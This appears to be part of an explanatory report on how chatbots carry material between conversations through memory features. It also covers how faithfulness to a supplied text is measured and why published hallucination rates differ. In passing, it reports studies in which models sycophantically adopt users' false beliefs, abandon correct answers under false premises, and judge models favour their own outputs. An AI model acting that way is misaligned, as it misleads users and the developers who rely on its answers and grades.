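Entrainment and induction heads together plausibly explain how "column D" got into the note. Entrainment makes "totals" slightly more likely at every point, and once the note contains "the totals in", an induction head can supply "column D". But "cell" and "formula" get a similar boost if they appeared in the spreadsheet chat, and neither ended up in the note. The head experiments also used a word or sentence placed directly before a question, in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so they don't show how strong the effect is after half an hour of conversation with a commercial chatbot.

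They also do not test whether it matters who wrote the earlier text. Niu and colleagues put only a space between the added text and the question, but in a chat, control tokens mark who wrote each message. These tokens may matter, since GPT-5.2 apologised for the filler text in its own turns. When Liu and Chu put a model's own answer before the question, two of the three chat models were about as accurate as before, but Gemma's accuracy fell by 28 points. Moving the same sentence between the user's and the assistant's turns could show whether a model gives extra weight to its own words.

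Models don't always stick to what they have written. In *TRUTH DECAY* (2025), a study of sycophancy over several turns, models that started with a wrong answer changed it up to 50% of the time by the fourth turn, while those that started with a right answer changed it about 10% of the time. If earlier words only reinforced themselves, models should change right and wrong answers equally often.

Copying words also can't fully explain how a goal carries over. The note could have thanked Tom for "keeping the stock figures straight" even if none of those words had come up before. The goal may carry over because a conversation changes the model's internal state in a more general way. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports such shifts during a chat about chakras. The shifts partly reversed when the researchers added a final exchange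 in which the user asked for a review of the conversation and the model criticised its own replies, even though all the earlier text was still there. They attribute the reversal to the model's new role as a critic.

A finished task might similarly leave a model in a state that favours more of the same work, and telling it that the task is over might partly reverse this. But the chakras experiment didn't involve a change of task, and in Sinha and colleagues' tests, announcing a new topic helped some models much more than others.

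## Can material from one chat turn up in another?

A new chat normally starts without the old transcript or any internal state it produced, so the model can't copy from the earlier messages. If the shop worker asks for the note to Tom in a new chat and "column D" turns up again, either the phrase reached the model some other way or the model happened to make it up.

| Route | What reaches the new chat | Where to look for it |
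|---|---|---|
| Stored memories | Notes or a summary from earlier chats | The memory settings |
| Search of past chats | Passages from old conversations | A tool call or a list of sources near the reply |
| Projects and custom instructions | Files, notes and instructions that several chats share | The project or the settings |
| Training | No text, only habits in the weights | The same request with the other routes closed |

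In the first three cases, software adds text to the provided context, and the user can often find it.

### What ChatGPT and Claude bring into a new chat

OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT may use sources including past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files in the user's library and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. Saved memories are details that the user asked ChatGPT to remember or that it saved as useful. A newer version of the memory feature also keeps a running summary.

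ChatGPT looks through all this for context when doing so is likely to improve the answer, not for every reply. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives the example of a user who once mentioned liking Thai food and later asks what to have for lunch. ChatGPT may take the earlier remark into account. Remembered details can also change the wording of a web search, so an old remark can affect which pages the model reads even if the answer never mentions it.

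Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes two ways Claude can carry material from one chat to another. Claude saves notes by topic during a chat, and on paid plans it can also search old chats when the user refers to them. An older version, which some business customers still have, summarises the user's chats every 24 hours and adds the summary to every new chat outside a project. Users can also import memories from other companies' assistants, so something they told one chatbot can turn up in another.

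Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* explains that Claude's chats now share their memory with Cowork, a tool that users give whole tasks to. Details from a budget that Cowork prepared could therefore be available when the user later opens a chat and asks for a letter.

Projects limit this sharing. Claude keeps a separate memory for each project, which Anthropic presented as a way to avoid mixing unrelated details. ChatGPT has a similar "project-only" setting. But chats within a project can still share material, so a "Shop" project with both stock sheets and staff letters wouldn't keep them apart.

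Deleting the old chat may not help either, because in both products a note made from that chat can remain until the user deletes it separately.

The worker could test whether memory is responsible by repeating the request several times with memory off. In ChatGPT, a temporary chat with the "Unpersonalized" option leaves out existing memories and custom instructions. In Claude, pausing memory is a surer way to keep old notes out than using an incognito chat, which Anthropic describes mainly as a chat that Claude won't remember afterwards. If "column D" appears repeatedly with memory on and never with it off, a stored note is the likely cause. ChatGPT may also list its sources below a reply, though OpenAI warns that the list may not show everything that shaped the answer.

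### Testing models with notes they shouldn't use

Even a correct note can make an answer worse. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models for *cross-domain leakage*, in which an irrelevant memory from one part of a user's life inappropriately influences an answer about another. The nine domains include health, work, education, and money and law. Taking a food allergy into account in a dinner plan also crosses domains, but it doesn't count as leakage because the allergy is relevant.

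In one example, a user asks for visually stunning documentaries about deep-sea exploration. A stored note records that the user nearly drowned while scuba diving and fears deep water. Models brought up the phobia and warned the user instead of just recommending films. The warning was unnecessary because the user had asked for such films, though some people might appreciate it.

The researchers built such cases by searching for ones that models get wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a few notes about an imaginary user and a question. A search program then had it vary both, and favoured versions that made three target models fail. Three other models served as a second filter. For leakage, the search produced 875 candidates. The filter and the removal of near-duplicates left 251, of which 204 passed human review, and the final set has 200. Another model added irrelevant notes to make the profiles more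 realistic, bringing the average to ten notes per user.

A second set of 200 cases tests *memory-induced sycophancy*, where the model answers a neutral question by adopting a strong or false belief from the notes. The remaining 100 cases are a control in which the model should use a memory. For example, a user might ask for sources for "my book" when only a stored note gives the book's topic. Without this control, a model could get a perfect score by ignoring every note.

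Each model received all the notes in a system prompt based on ChatGPT's. It answered each leakage and sycophancy question three times, and failed the case if any reply failed. It answered each control question once, and failed if it missed any of the relevant notes. The table gives failure rates for six of the models and the median for all 18. The medians for a single reply are calculated from the individual results.

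| Model | Leakage, one reply | Leakage, any of three | Sycophancy, any of three | Useful notes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.5% | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 7% | 13% | 88% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 18% | 87.5% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.5% | 59.5% | 100% | 4% |
| Grok 4 | 55% | 86% | 100% | 5% |
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 76% | 91% | 100% | 12% |
| Median of all 18 | 28% | 53% | 97.8% | 16.5% |

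GPT-4o's low leakage is less impressive than it looks, because it also failed to make full use of the notes in over half the control cases. Claude Opus 4.5 did well on both measures, so a model can avoid leakage without ignoring its notes.

### How much do the failure rates mean?

The 53% median comes from cases the researchers selected for difficulty, and a single reply failed about half as often as a set of three, so the figure is not an estimate of how often memory spoils ordinary answers. Two of the tested models, Llama 4 Maverick and a version of Qwen3-235B, had also helped select the leakage cases, which probably makes their own rates look worse.

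The judge model, Kimi-K2-Thinking, was also somewhat strict. A human annotator checked 52 of its leakage decisions. Going by the paper's agreement figures, the judge flagged 25 answers and the annotator 20, with 17 in common. A case counts as failed if any of its three replies is bad, which makes this worse because each extra reply is another chance for a false alarm.

Pulipaka and colleagues took 50 questions from each set and replaced the notes with those of other imaginary users. Across the models in this test, leakage fell from a range of 4% to 59.5% to a range of 2% to 20%. Most of the failures therefore depended on a tempting connection between the note and the question, such as "deep water" and "deep-sea". A stored note about column D has no obvious connection with a thank-you note, so it would probably leak less often than the notes in the benchmark, though one that also named Tom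 might be riskier.

The sycophancy figures need more caution. Adding the notes raised the failure rate a great deal, but five models that answered the same questions without notes still failed about 30% of the time on average. The judge could see the notes even when the model couldn't, so it may have counted answers as failures when they matched the user's belief by coincidence.

Some of the cases are also debatable. In one, the user is writing a book arguing that the positions of the planets at two people's births determine whether they are compatible. They ask which signs of conflict "a chapter" on the challenges between two partners should explain. The researchers count an astrological answer as sycophantic because the question is neutral. But the chapter could easily be for the user's own book, and then an answer without astrology wouldn't give the user what they asked for. A model can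 help write such a chapter without endorsing astrology, though a judge may find it hard to tell helping from endorsing.

### Organising or filtering the notes

If models treat every note in a list as something they should use, arranging the notes differently might help. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, using the PersistBench questions on seven models. They kept the wording of the notes and changed only how the notes appeared in the prompt.

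In the simplest version, a model sorted the notes under eleven fixed headings, such as health, employment and finance. In a "dynamic" version, it could also add its own headings. A third version divided each heading into smaller groups. The dynamic version reduced leakage in all seven models, by an average of 8.8%, compared with 5.7% for the fixed headings and 4.2% for the smaller groups.

The paper's abstract doesn't specify whether the 8.8% is relative, but the results for individual models show that it is in percentage points. DeepSeek V3.2, for example, fell from 69% to 55%, and GPT-OSS 120B from 51% to 41%. The dynamic headings therefore reduced the average from 56.2% with an ordinary list to about 47%, a relative fall of about 16%.

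Both conditions contained the same information, so its layout is part of the cause. But most of the leakage remained. Headings can't help much when a note belongs under several of them, or when a note in one group is obviously linked to a question about another. The experiment changed the order of the notes as well as adding headings, so we can't tell which made the difference. Sycophancy hardly changed, going from 96.5% with the list to about 95% with the new layouts.

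Instructions had a much larger effect on leakage. A prompt telling models to ignore the notes unless they were strictly necessary halved leakage in the ordinary list, from 56.2% to 28.1%, but failures to use helpful notes rose from 23.3% to 31.6%. The same models could therefore avoid many of the leaks when told to ignore the same notes. The dynamic headings, by contrast, slightly reduced failures to use helpful notes, from 23.3% to 20.7%.

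Another option is to keep irrelevant notes out of the prompt. A common method scores how close each note is in meaning to the question and includes only notes that score above a threshold. When Hannoon and colleagues set a threshold of 0.5, leakage fell to 24.4%, but models failed to use helpful notes in 71.3% of the control cases. Pulipaka and colleagues tried a stricter threshold of 0.6 on five models. The filter discarded nearly everything, which eliminated leakage but raised those failures from 20% to 97%. A user who asks for help with "my book" may need a note about medieval farming, even though the two phrases have little in common.

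Pulipaka and colleagues also had a separate language model choose which notes to provide. Leakage fell from 50% to 31%, while failures to use helpful notes rose only from 19% to 27%. The main test gave models every note, but OpenAI describes ChatGPT as selecting relevant context, so this test may be closer to current products. It doesn't reproduce either company's system.

None of these experiments tested how chatbots write their notes. If a chatbot saves an invented detail as a fact about the user, it can repeat that detail later even when it follows its notes perfectly. A chatbot may also never save sensitive details. By default, Anthropic doesn't store topics such as health, so Claude might not have saved the note about the fear of deep water.

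### Habits from training

A model may also start on a task that nobody has set in any chat. One hypothesis, *training residue*, is that the model worked through so many programming problems in training that it behaves as if it had been given one when the prompt contains none. Unlike memory, this wouldn't involve text from an earlier chat. The tendency would be in the model's weights, which are the same for every user, so turning memory off wouldn't stop it.

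Some evidence comes from letting models write with almost no prompt. Jack Morris generated about 10 million outputs from gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models. He reported a strong bias towards mathematics and code, according to *What GPT-OSS20b Outputs Tell Us About Its Training and Behavior*, a blog post that attempts to replicate his findings. Responses to many general prompts also drifted back to those subjects. With hardly any instructions, Llama models most often produce literary text, while Qwen models often produce multiple-choice questions.

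These outputs could be residue from training, but they don't show that such residue disrupts ordinary chats. The blog post suggests that Morris most likely left out the harmony format, whose control tokens mark who is speaking in gpt-oss chats. Without them, the model may simply continue text, and when the prompt is almost empty, it has to choose a subject. Mathematics may be common in its output because it was common in its training. The outputs also don't show which examples the model was trained on or which stage of training produced this behavior.

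Some of the text may not be a task. Together AI found that models sometimes repeated themselves when constraints were removed, and that gpt-oss tended to repeat the marks that open and close a block of code. A program that sorts outputs by subject might count such text as programming.

A better test would give a model complete chat requests on ordinary subjects, with memory off, and count how often an unrelated problem appears in the answers. Changing the share of such problems in the training data would show whether the training problems were the cause.

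OpenAI may also use chats from personal accounts to train its models if the user leaves that setting on. In principle, a detail from one chat could reach a later model this way. But the company would have to train and release that model first, so this can't explain why a phrase from Monday's chat turns up on Tuesday in the same model.

### Another person's information

The sources that OpenAI and Anthropic list are the user's own chats, files, notes and connected accounts, so ordinary memory leakage is a poor explanation for a reply that contains a stranger's private details. A software fault could instead put the wrong customer's record in the context, and the model might then report it accurately. Teaching the model to judge relevance wouldn't fix that fault, and the company would have to correct the software that controls access to the records.

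An unfamiliar name and address in an answer don't prove that material has carried over from another chat. The model may have invented them or found them in an email in the user's own Gmail account, or someone else may have used the same login. Real details can also come from training. Together AI reports that Llama models sometimes produced links to real people's Facebook and Instagram accounts, and a model can do that without access to anyone's chats.

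The user can check whether the details are real, whether they are public and whether they appear anywhere in the user's own account. If they are real and private, and the user can't find them in the account, the user should report a possible data breach to the company.

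## How is faithfulness to a supplied text measured?

Developers have to check thousands of answers, so they use a standard procedure. A grader, either a person or a program, splits each answer into claims and looks in the supplied text for a passage that bears on each one. The grader then labels each claim as supported by the text, contradicted by it or absent from it, and combines the labels into a score.

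### From claims to a score

Suppose a user gives a chatbot the leaflet for a painkiller to summarize, and the summary contains eight claims.

| Claim in the summary | In the leaflet | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The tablets treat pain and fever. | The same | Supported |
| Adults can take them. | The same | Supported |
| Children under 12 should not. | The same | Supported |
| Wait four hours between doses. | The same | Supported |
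| Take no more than twelve a day. | No more than eight a day | Contradicted |
| The tablets contain lactose. | The same | Supported |
| Store them below 25 °C. | The same | Supported |
| They work faster on an empty stomach. | Nothing | Absent |

The leaflet supports six of the eight claims, so the score is 6/8, or 0.75. A summary that got the daily limit right but gave the wrong storage temperature, 30 °C, would also score 0.75, though that mistake is much less dangerous. If the wrong limit were the only fault, the score would rise to 0.875, higher than that of a summary with two minor faults, even though the wrong limit could cause an overdose. A developer can prevent this by listing the critical claims in advance and failing any answer that gets one of them wrong, regardless of its score.

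The score also depends on how the grader splits the sentences. If the claims about adults and children counted as one, the same summary would score 5/7, or 0.71.

Many benchmarks use a stricter rule and call a summary faithful only if every sentence is. If one of three sentences is unfaithful, the average sentence score is 0.67 but the strict score is 0. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested whether people apply the strict rule when they label a whole summary. They had five judge models label every sentence in four sets of summaries, then compared both scores with the human labels. In two of the sets, the average matched the human labels better than the strict score did for all five judges. In the other two, it did so for three of the five.

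This might only reflect the judges' mistakes, which the strict rule magnifies. If a judge wrongly flags 10% of good sentences at random, a perfect summary of eight sentences passes only 43% of the time. To check this, the researchers had a person label 492 sentences. The best judge disagreed with that person on 10% to 14% of them, depending on the set, and the worst on up to 29%. Even that rate was within the limits the researchers' argument required.

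A reviewer also checked summaries that people had called faithful but in which all five judges had flagged at least one sentence, not necessarily the same one. Of the 78 sentences that all five had flagged, the reviewer confirmed 61 as unfaithful. Some of these were leftover website text rather than false statements. Even so, a judge model that agrees well with people's overall labels may just be lenient in the same way people are.

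### People who mark the faulty words

A more precise method is to have people highlight the exact words that the text doesn't support. For *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) collected nearly 18,000 answers from six models, all now old. The models answered everyday questions, each from three passages, summarised news articles, or described businesses from structured records. Annotators marked each faulty stretch of words as a conflict with the text or an unsupported addition, and as evident or subtle.

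One passage about pregnancy scans recommended having 3D scans between 20 and 32 weeks and added that the best pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks. The model's answer gave 20 to 32 weeks as the range for the best pictures. Both numbers are in the passage, but the annotators marked the phrase as an evident conflict.

Two people labelled each answer separately. Their labels were consistent for 91.8% of whole answers but only 78.8% of marked stretches of text, so people find it easier to agree on whether an answer has a fault than on where the fault is. A third person reviewed the cases with large differences.

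Some disagreements come from the rules rather than from careless reading. If an answer named a local official who wasn't in the article, the annotators marked the name as a hallucination even if it might be right, but gave it an extra tag. They did the same when a business record had a blank field, such as outdoor seating, and the model wrote that the business had none. A developer who wants to allow true additions can use the tags to exclude those cases.

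### Trained classifiers and judge models

Human annotation is slow and expensive, so developers usually automate the grading. An *entailment classifier* is a model trained on pairs of texts to estimate whether one supports the other. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* uses one such classifier, AlignScore, for comparison. AlignScore returns a number for each pair, without reasons, and the developer has to choose the cut-off between supported and unsupported. A classifier that sees one passage at a time can also miss support that depends on two. If one page of the leaflet sets a full dose at two tablets and another sets the limit at eight tablets a day, together they support "no more than four full doses a day", but neither page does alone.

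A judge model can read the whole text and explain its verdict. RAGTruth compared two judge models with a version of Llama 2 13B trained on its own annotations to point out faulty words. In the table, *precision* is the share of a grader's flags that matched the annotators', and *recall* is the share of the annotators' flags that the grader found.

| Grader | Whole answers: precision / recall | Exact words: precision / recall |
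|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 37.1% / 92.3% | 7.8% / 35.3% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 46.9% / 97.9% | 18.4% / 60.9% |
| Trained Llama 2 13B | 76.9% / 80.7% | 55.6% / 50.2% |

GPT-4-turbo missed hardly any faulty answers, but more than half of the answers it flagged were fine according to the annotators. The trained model raised fewer false alarms but missed 45% of the faulty news summaries, even though it had the advantage of learning from the same annotators' labels. The researchers also used the trained model to choose between answers from two weaker models. When they chose at random, 52.4% of the answers contained a hallucination. When they accepted only answers in which the trained model found no hallucinations, they had an answer for 328 of 450 requests, and 19.3% of those answers still contained one.

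These judges are obsolete, but the method is still in use. One popular version is the faithfulness score that Es, James and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Ragas*, a set of automatic measures for systems that answer from retrieved documents. A language model first rewrites the answer as a list of short statements. It then decides, with a brief explanation, whether the supplied text supports each one. The score is

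$$F = \frac{|V|}{|S|}$$

where $|S|$ is the number of statements and $|V|$ is the number that the model judged to be supported. The verdict on each statement is only yes or no, so the score treats the contradicted daily limit and the unmentioned empty stomach as the same kind of fault.

Es and colleagues tested RAGAS on an easy task. For each of 50 Wikipedia pages, ChatGPT answered a question once with the page's introduction and once without it, and people chose the more faithful answer. RAGAS gave that answer the higher score in 95% of cases. When asked directly to score the answers out of 10, ChatGPT gave the higher score to the one people chose in 72% of cases, so splitting answers into statements, as RAGAS does, seems to help. But success on this task doesn't show that a RAGAS score of 0.75 means three-quarters of the claims are supported. Roig cites a later evaluation in which the correlation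 between RAGAS measures and human ratings averaged only 0.55.

### How reliable are recent judge models?

Average scores can hide a lot of disagreement. Suppose a person and a judge model each check 100 claims and each find 20 unsupported, but only 10 of these are the same claims. Both report a faithfulness of 0.80, and they agree on 80 of the 100 labels. Two graders who each flagged 20 claims at random would agree on 68, however. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

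$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.375$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

*Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) tested a chatbot that helps students with policy questions. Average groundedness was 1.667 out of 2 when GPT-5.4 was the judge and 1.632 when humans were, but the kappa for individual answers was only 0.400. On correctness, GPT-5.4 gave higher scores than the human raters (1.442 against 1.240), and kappa fell to 0.144. Kappa tends to be low when most answers get the same score, because chance agreement is then high. Even so, the similar groundedness averages don't mean that GPT-5.4 and the human raters found the same faults.

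Judges also disagree with each other. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to rescore 220 answers that RAGAS had scored with GPT-5.1 as its judge. With scores split at the midpoint, the two judges agreed on 78.2% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.353. The paper therefore relies on rankings and differences between systems rather than absolute scores. No person labelled these answers, so the comparison can't show which judge was wrong.

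*Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) reports better results for claims from AI search answers. Three judge models agreed with one annotator on 90.1% to 95.0% of about 100 claims, and with another annotator on 80.4% to 90.2% of a different set. The two annotators agreed with each other on 87.8% of the 49 claims they both labelled. Many of the disagreements were about how strictly to read a claim. For example, GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that the second annotator accepted, apparently because it applied the rule against overstatement more strictly.

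Judge models can also favour their own answers, as Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) note in *MÖVE*, a benchmark for German public administration. *MÖVE* combines judge models with other kinds of measure because of biases like this.

Rankings seem more reliable than individual verdicts. When *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* replaced its judge for long answers, the new judge found fewer hallucinations but ranked the answers similarly. A judge is therefore safer for comparing two versions of a chatbot than for deciding whether a particular claim is supported. A difference between scores of 0.75 and 0.78 means very little if they come from different judges.

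### Separating misreading from invention

A developer can't tell from a single score whether a model misread the text or added something to it. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (Perez, 2026) introduces a geographic benchmark that separates these two errors. Software counted the residents, shops, buildings and other features within walking distance of a point in Chicago, Paris and Hanoi, and put the figures into a short brief. Models then answered questions about each place, under instructions to rely on the brief first, never contradict it, and use general knowledge only where the brief had no information.

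Perez gives every claim one of four labels, based on where it came from and whether it is correct. He illustrates the labels with a made-up answer about Paris.

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Brief-true | Correct use of the text | The area has 8,440 residents. |
| Brief-false | Misreading of the text | It has over 90 restaurants (the brief lists 79). |
| Recall | Correct outside knowledge | The neighbourhood is the Marais. |
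| Hallucination | Invention | Three metro stations are nearby (the brief doesn't cover transport). |

The full example has six claims. Three are brief-true, and each of the other three labels applies to one claim. A yes-or-no faithfulness score would be 3/6, with the restaurants, the Marais and the metro stations all counting against the model. The four labels show that the model took four claims from the brief, misreading one, and added two from outside, inventing one. Telling the model not to add anything might remove the metro stations, but it wouldn't correct the number of restaurants.

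The last question about each place contained a false premise. For example, the Chicago brief listed no supermarkets, but the user praised the area for having supermarkets within an easy walk. Llama 3.1 8B correctly reported in its first two answers that there were none, but then accepted the user's claim in eight of ten runs. Across the three places, it scored 2 out of 30 for resisting the false premise. Gemma 3 12B scored 4, and the newer Gemma 4 12B scored 22.5 or 23, depending on whether it reasoned before answering. A test with only neutral questions would not have shown this difference, since several models that accepted the false premise had read the brief accurately.

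The labels were less clear when the user's premise sounded plausible. In the Hanoi case, the user claimed that hardly anyone lived in the tourist district. Most models agreed, citing the brief's warning that resident counts *can* be low in commercial areas. This counted as misreading, while accepting the user's claim about supermarkets in the Chicago case counted as invention, though the models had given in to the user in both cases.

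Perez ran each set of questions ten times because the same model could give opposite results. Gemma 3 12B rejected the supermarkets in some runs and apologised for its earlier, correct answer in others.

The judge, Claude Fable 5.1, labelled the claims. A person also labelled 2,203 of them, and the two agreed on 85.0%, with a kappa of 0.685. In 88 of the 330 disagreements, the person labelled a general remark, such as that convenience stores have little fresh produce, as a fair inference from the brief, while the judge labelled it as outside knowledge. When Perez reduced the labels to acceptable or error, agreement rose to 91.6%. The judge was usually stricter, but its error rates ranked the models in nearly the same order as the person's. The overall error rates are therefore more certain than the boundary between using the text and adding to it.

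### Writing the documents from the answers

Roig's benchmark, RIKER, avoids judge models by starting with the answers. Software fills a database with invented people, leases, sales visits and staff reviews, then uses templates to turn the records into documents. The same people appear throughout, so a sales agent who closes a lease can also have a staff review. Roig calls this a "Coherent Simulated Universe". Without it, an employee might have a different manager in every document, and questions that combine several documents would make no sense.

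Because the database already contains every fact, software can write the questions and check the answers. A question may be about the rent in one lease or the total rent a landlord collected in a given month. Roig can also generate a new set of names and documents whenever he needs one, so a model can't have learned the answers in training.

Some questions are about people who appear in none of the documents. Their names come from the same list as the names in the documents, so they look plausible, but the only correct answer is "unknown". Other questions ask for a detail that a particular document lacks, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause, so any specific answer must be invented.

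Results for two models show why these questions need a separate score. Both had to answer from about 32,000 tokens of documents.

| Measure | Qwen3-Next-80B | Qwen3-Coder-480B |
|---|---|---|
| Combined faithfulness | 86.0% | 86.0% |
| Correct when the answer was in one document | 91.4% | 84.5% |
| Invented an answer when there was none | 40.9% | 6.8% |

The combined scores are identical because most of the questions had an answer in the documents. A company searching its leases might prefer the first model if its records were complete, but the second would be much safer if they had gaps.

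The invention rates are rough because only about 10% of the 110 questions at this length had no answer. Each rate therefore depends on about eleven questions, repeated eight times. With longer documents and more questions, Qwen3-Next-80B's invention rate was 9.6%. Longer documents are unlikely to make a model invent less, so the choice of questions probably explains much of the difference.

The method also suits short answers better than free writing. Software can check a rent figure, but it can't easily check whether a summary implies something the lease doesn't support. Some questions require the model to reply with only a number, which can make it less likely to report that something is missing, as OpenAI found with the missing images. Roig, who works for the AI company Kamiwaza, describes success on RIKER as necessary but not sufficient for reliable work with real documents.

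### When refusing raises the score

A faithfulness score measures only the errors in an answer, not its omissions. If the leaflet summary consisted only of "The tablets treat pain and fever", it would score 1.0 despite omitting the daily limit.

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, measured both sides of this. They hid invented facts in a long text made from Balzac's novels and asked four models about them. One prompt asked for the most logical answer or a reasonable inference. The other added strict instructions against making things up, such as to say it didn't know if the answer wasn't in the text. The table shows each model's scores on the longest text it could take, first with the ordinary prompt and then with the strict one. *Faithfulness* here means avoiding fabrication.

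| Model | Faithfulness | Stated facts found | Correct inferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5-mini | 73% / 90% | 89% / 72% | 88% / 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84% / 87% | 99% / 97% | 92% / 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% / 86% | 99% / 97% | 98% / 99% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78% / 77% | 68% / 67% | 48% / 48% |

The strict prompt raised ChatGPT-5-mini's faithfulness by 17 points but lowered the share of stated facts it found by 17 points. The researchers attribute the loss to refusals when the facts were buried deep in a long text. Averaged over all text lengths, the gain was larger than the loss, with faithfulness rising from 74.1% to 89.8% and the share of stated facts found falling from 96.4% to 90.3%. DeepSeek became somewhat more faithful and still found nearly as many stated facts, and the prompt made little difference to the other two models, so telling a model not to invent details doesn't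 always lead to refusals.

GPT-5-mini graded all the answers and may have favoured those from ChatGPT-5-mini. Such a bias would affect comparisons between models more than the comparison between the two prompts.

Faithfulness needs a companion measure, such as *coverage*, which is the share of the questions answered by the document that a chatbot also answers correctly. If a document answers only 80 of 100 questions, coverage is calculated from those 80.

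| Chatbot | Correct answers | Wrong or invented answers | Refusals | Replies without a false claim | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72 | 18 | 10 | 82% | 90% |
| Cautious | 56 | 4 | 40 | 96% | 70% |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100% | 0% |

The last chatbot has a perfect faithfulness score but is useless. Whether the cautious one is better than the ordinary one depends on how heavily errors should be penalized, as in exam marking. A developer who publishes only the fifth column hides the choice of penalty from readers.

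For longer answers, some tests combine the two measures. The long-form task in *HalluLens* uses the share of claims that are supported, $P$, and the number of supported claims relative to a fixed quota, $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* uses a quota of 32 claims. The leaflet summary, with six supported claims out of eight, would have $P = 0.75$ and $R = 6/32$, for a score of 0.30. Such a quota may suit an encyclopedia article, but it penalizes a summary for being short. For a leaflet, it makes more sense to list the facts the reader needs and count how many the summary gives correctly.

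### Detecting errors without the source

All these methods need the source text or an answer key. Uncertainty estimates need neither at the moment of checking, because they look for signs that the model was unsure. The simplest adds up how improbable the model found each token of its own answer:

$$U = -\sum_{t} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y_t$ is the token at step $t$. Other methods compare several answers to the same question, examine the model's attention or ask the model whether its answer is correct.

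*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* tested 46 such estimates on three small models from 2023. Most were moderate or good at detecting wrong answers to short factual questions. As a group, they were much closer to chance at detecting whether RAGTruth answers kept to a supplied text. For Llama 2 13B, the best signal was the length of the answer, with an AUROC of 0.75. An estimate based on attention reached 0.69, and asking the model about its own answer gave 0.67 at best.

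Length predicts which answers are faulty partly because a single error makes the whole answer count as faulty. If each sentence had a 5% chance of containing an error, 19% of four-sentence answers and 64% of twenty-sentence answers would be faulty. In the study, the share of Llama 2 13B's answers that were faulty rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. When the researchers compared only answers of similar length, length predicted faulty answers little better than chance.

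Some estimates contained information beyond length. For Mistral 7B, the probability-based score above kept an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.75 within each fifth, but for the two Llama models it fell to around chance or below. Developers would therefore have to test an estimate on their own model and task before relying on it.

A model's uncertainty probably won't reveal all of these errors. A model that changes the museum's closing day from Wednesday to Tuesday may be confident even though it contradicts the notice, because its training strongly favours Tuesday.

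### A test for carryover

A faithfulness score can miss carryover, such as "column D" in the note to Tom, because the old material is in the context. RAGAS has a separate relevance score. A model writes questions that the answer would fit, and software compares them with the user's actual question. But mentioning column D in Tom's thank-you note might hardly change this score, because the note still fits the request fairly well.

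A better test gives a model the same request in different chats and compares the answers. The request could be "Write a short thank-you note to Tom for covering my shift, and mention the day he worked."

| Earlier in the chat | A good reply | Faults the test can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Leaves the day blank or asks for it | An invented day |
| A related task, such as a rota showing that Tom covered the shift on Saturday | Names Saturday | Ignoring relevant material, or adding other details from the rota |
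| An unrelated task, such as the stock spreadsheet | Leaves the day blank or asks for it | An invented day, or details from the spreadsheet |

The related task has the same purpose as the coverage score. A model that ignored its whole history would never mention column D, but it would also fail to find Saturday in the rota.

Each earlier task should contain a few details that would rarely turn up by chance, such as "bay 47" in the spreadsheet. The tester should search every note, including those from fresh chats, for all of these details. Suppose 30 of 100 notes from fresh chats name a day, as do 31 of 100 written after the spreadsheet. The spreadsheet then has little effect on how often the model invents a day. If stock details appear in 12 of the notes written after the spreadsheet and in none of the fresh ones, the earlier task is the likely cause. This search measures which details appear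 in the answer, whereas the over-carry rate is based on the messages a model lists as relevant.

The tester has to keep the model version, settings and wording of the request the same, with memory off. A further set of chats, with small talk as long as the spreadsheet task, would show whether a long history does harm whatever it contains. The tester also needs many repeats, because if no stock details appear in ten notes, the true rate could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). If none appear in 100 notes, that limit falls to 3%.

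Searching for particular words will miss a phrase like "keeping the stock figures straight" in a thank-you note to Tom. So a person should also read a random sample of the notes, without knowing which chat each came from, and mark anything the request gave no reason to include.

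## How often do current chatbots fail, and why do published rates disagree?

Three well-known public tests give very different failure rates for the same model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Vectara, a company that sells tools for detecting and correcting hallucinations, measures how often a model's summary of an article contains something the article doesn't support. Google's FACTS Grounding tests longer answers based on a supplied document. Google published scores for late 2025 in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025). AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, asks factual questions without a document and measures how often a model answers wrongly when it could have declined.

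| Test | Date of score | Gemini 3 Pro's failures | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectara | Late 2025 | 13.6% of the summaries it wrote | Unsupported content |
| FACTS Grounding | December 2025 | 31% of all requests | An ungrounded answer, or one that misses the request |
| AA-Omniscience | April 2026 | 44% of all questions | Anything except a correct answer, including "I don't know" |

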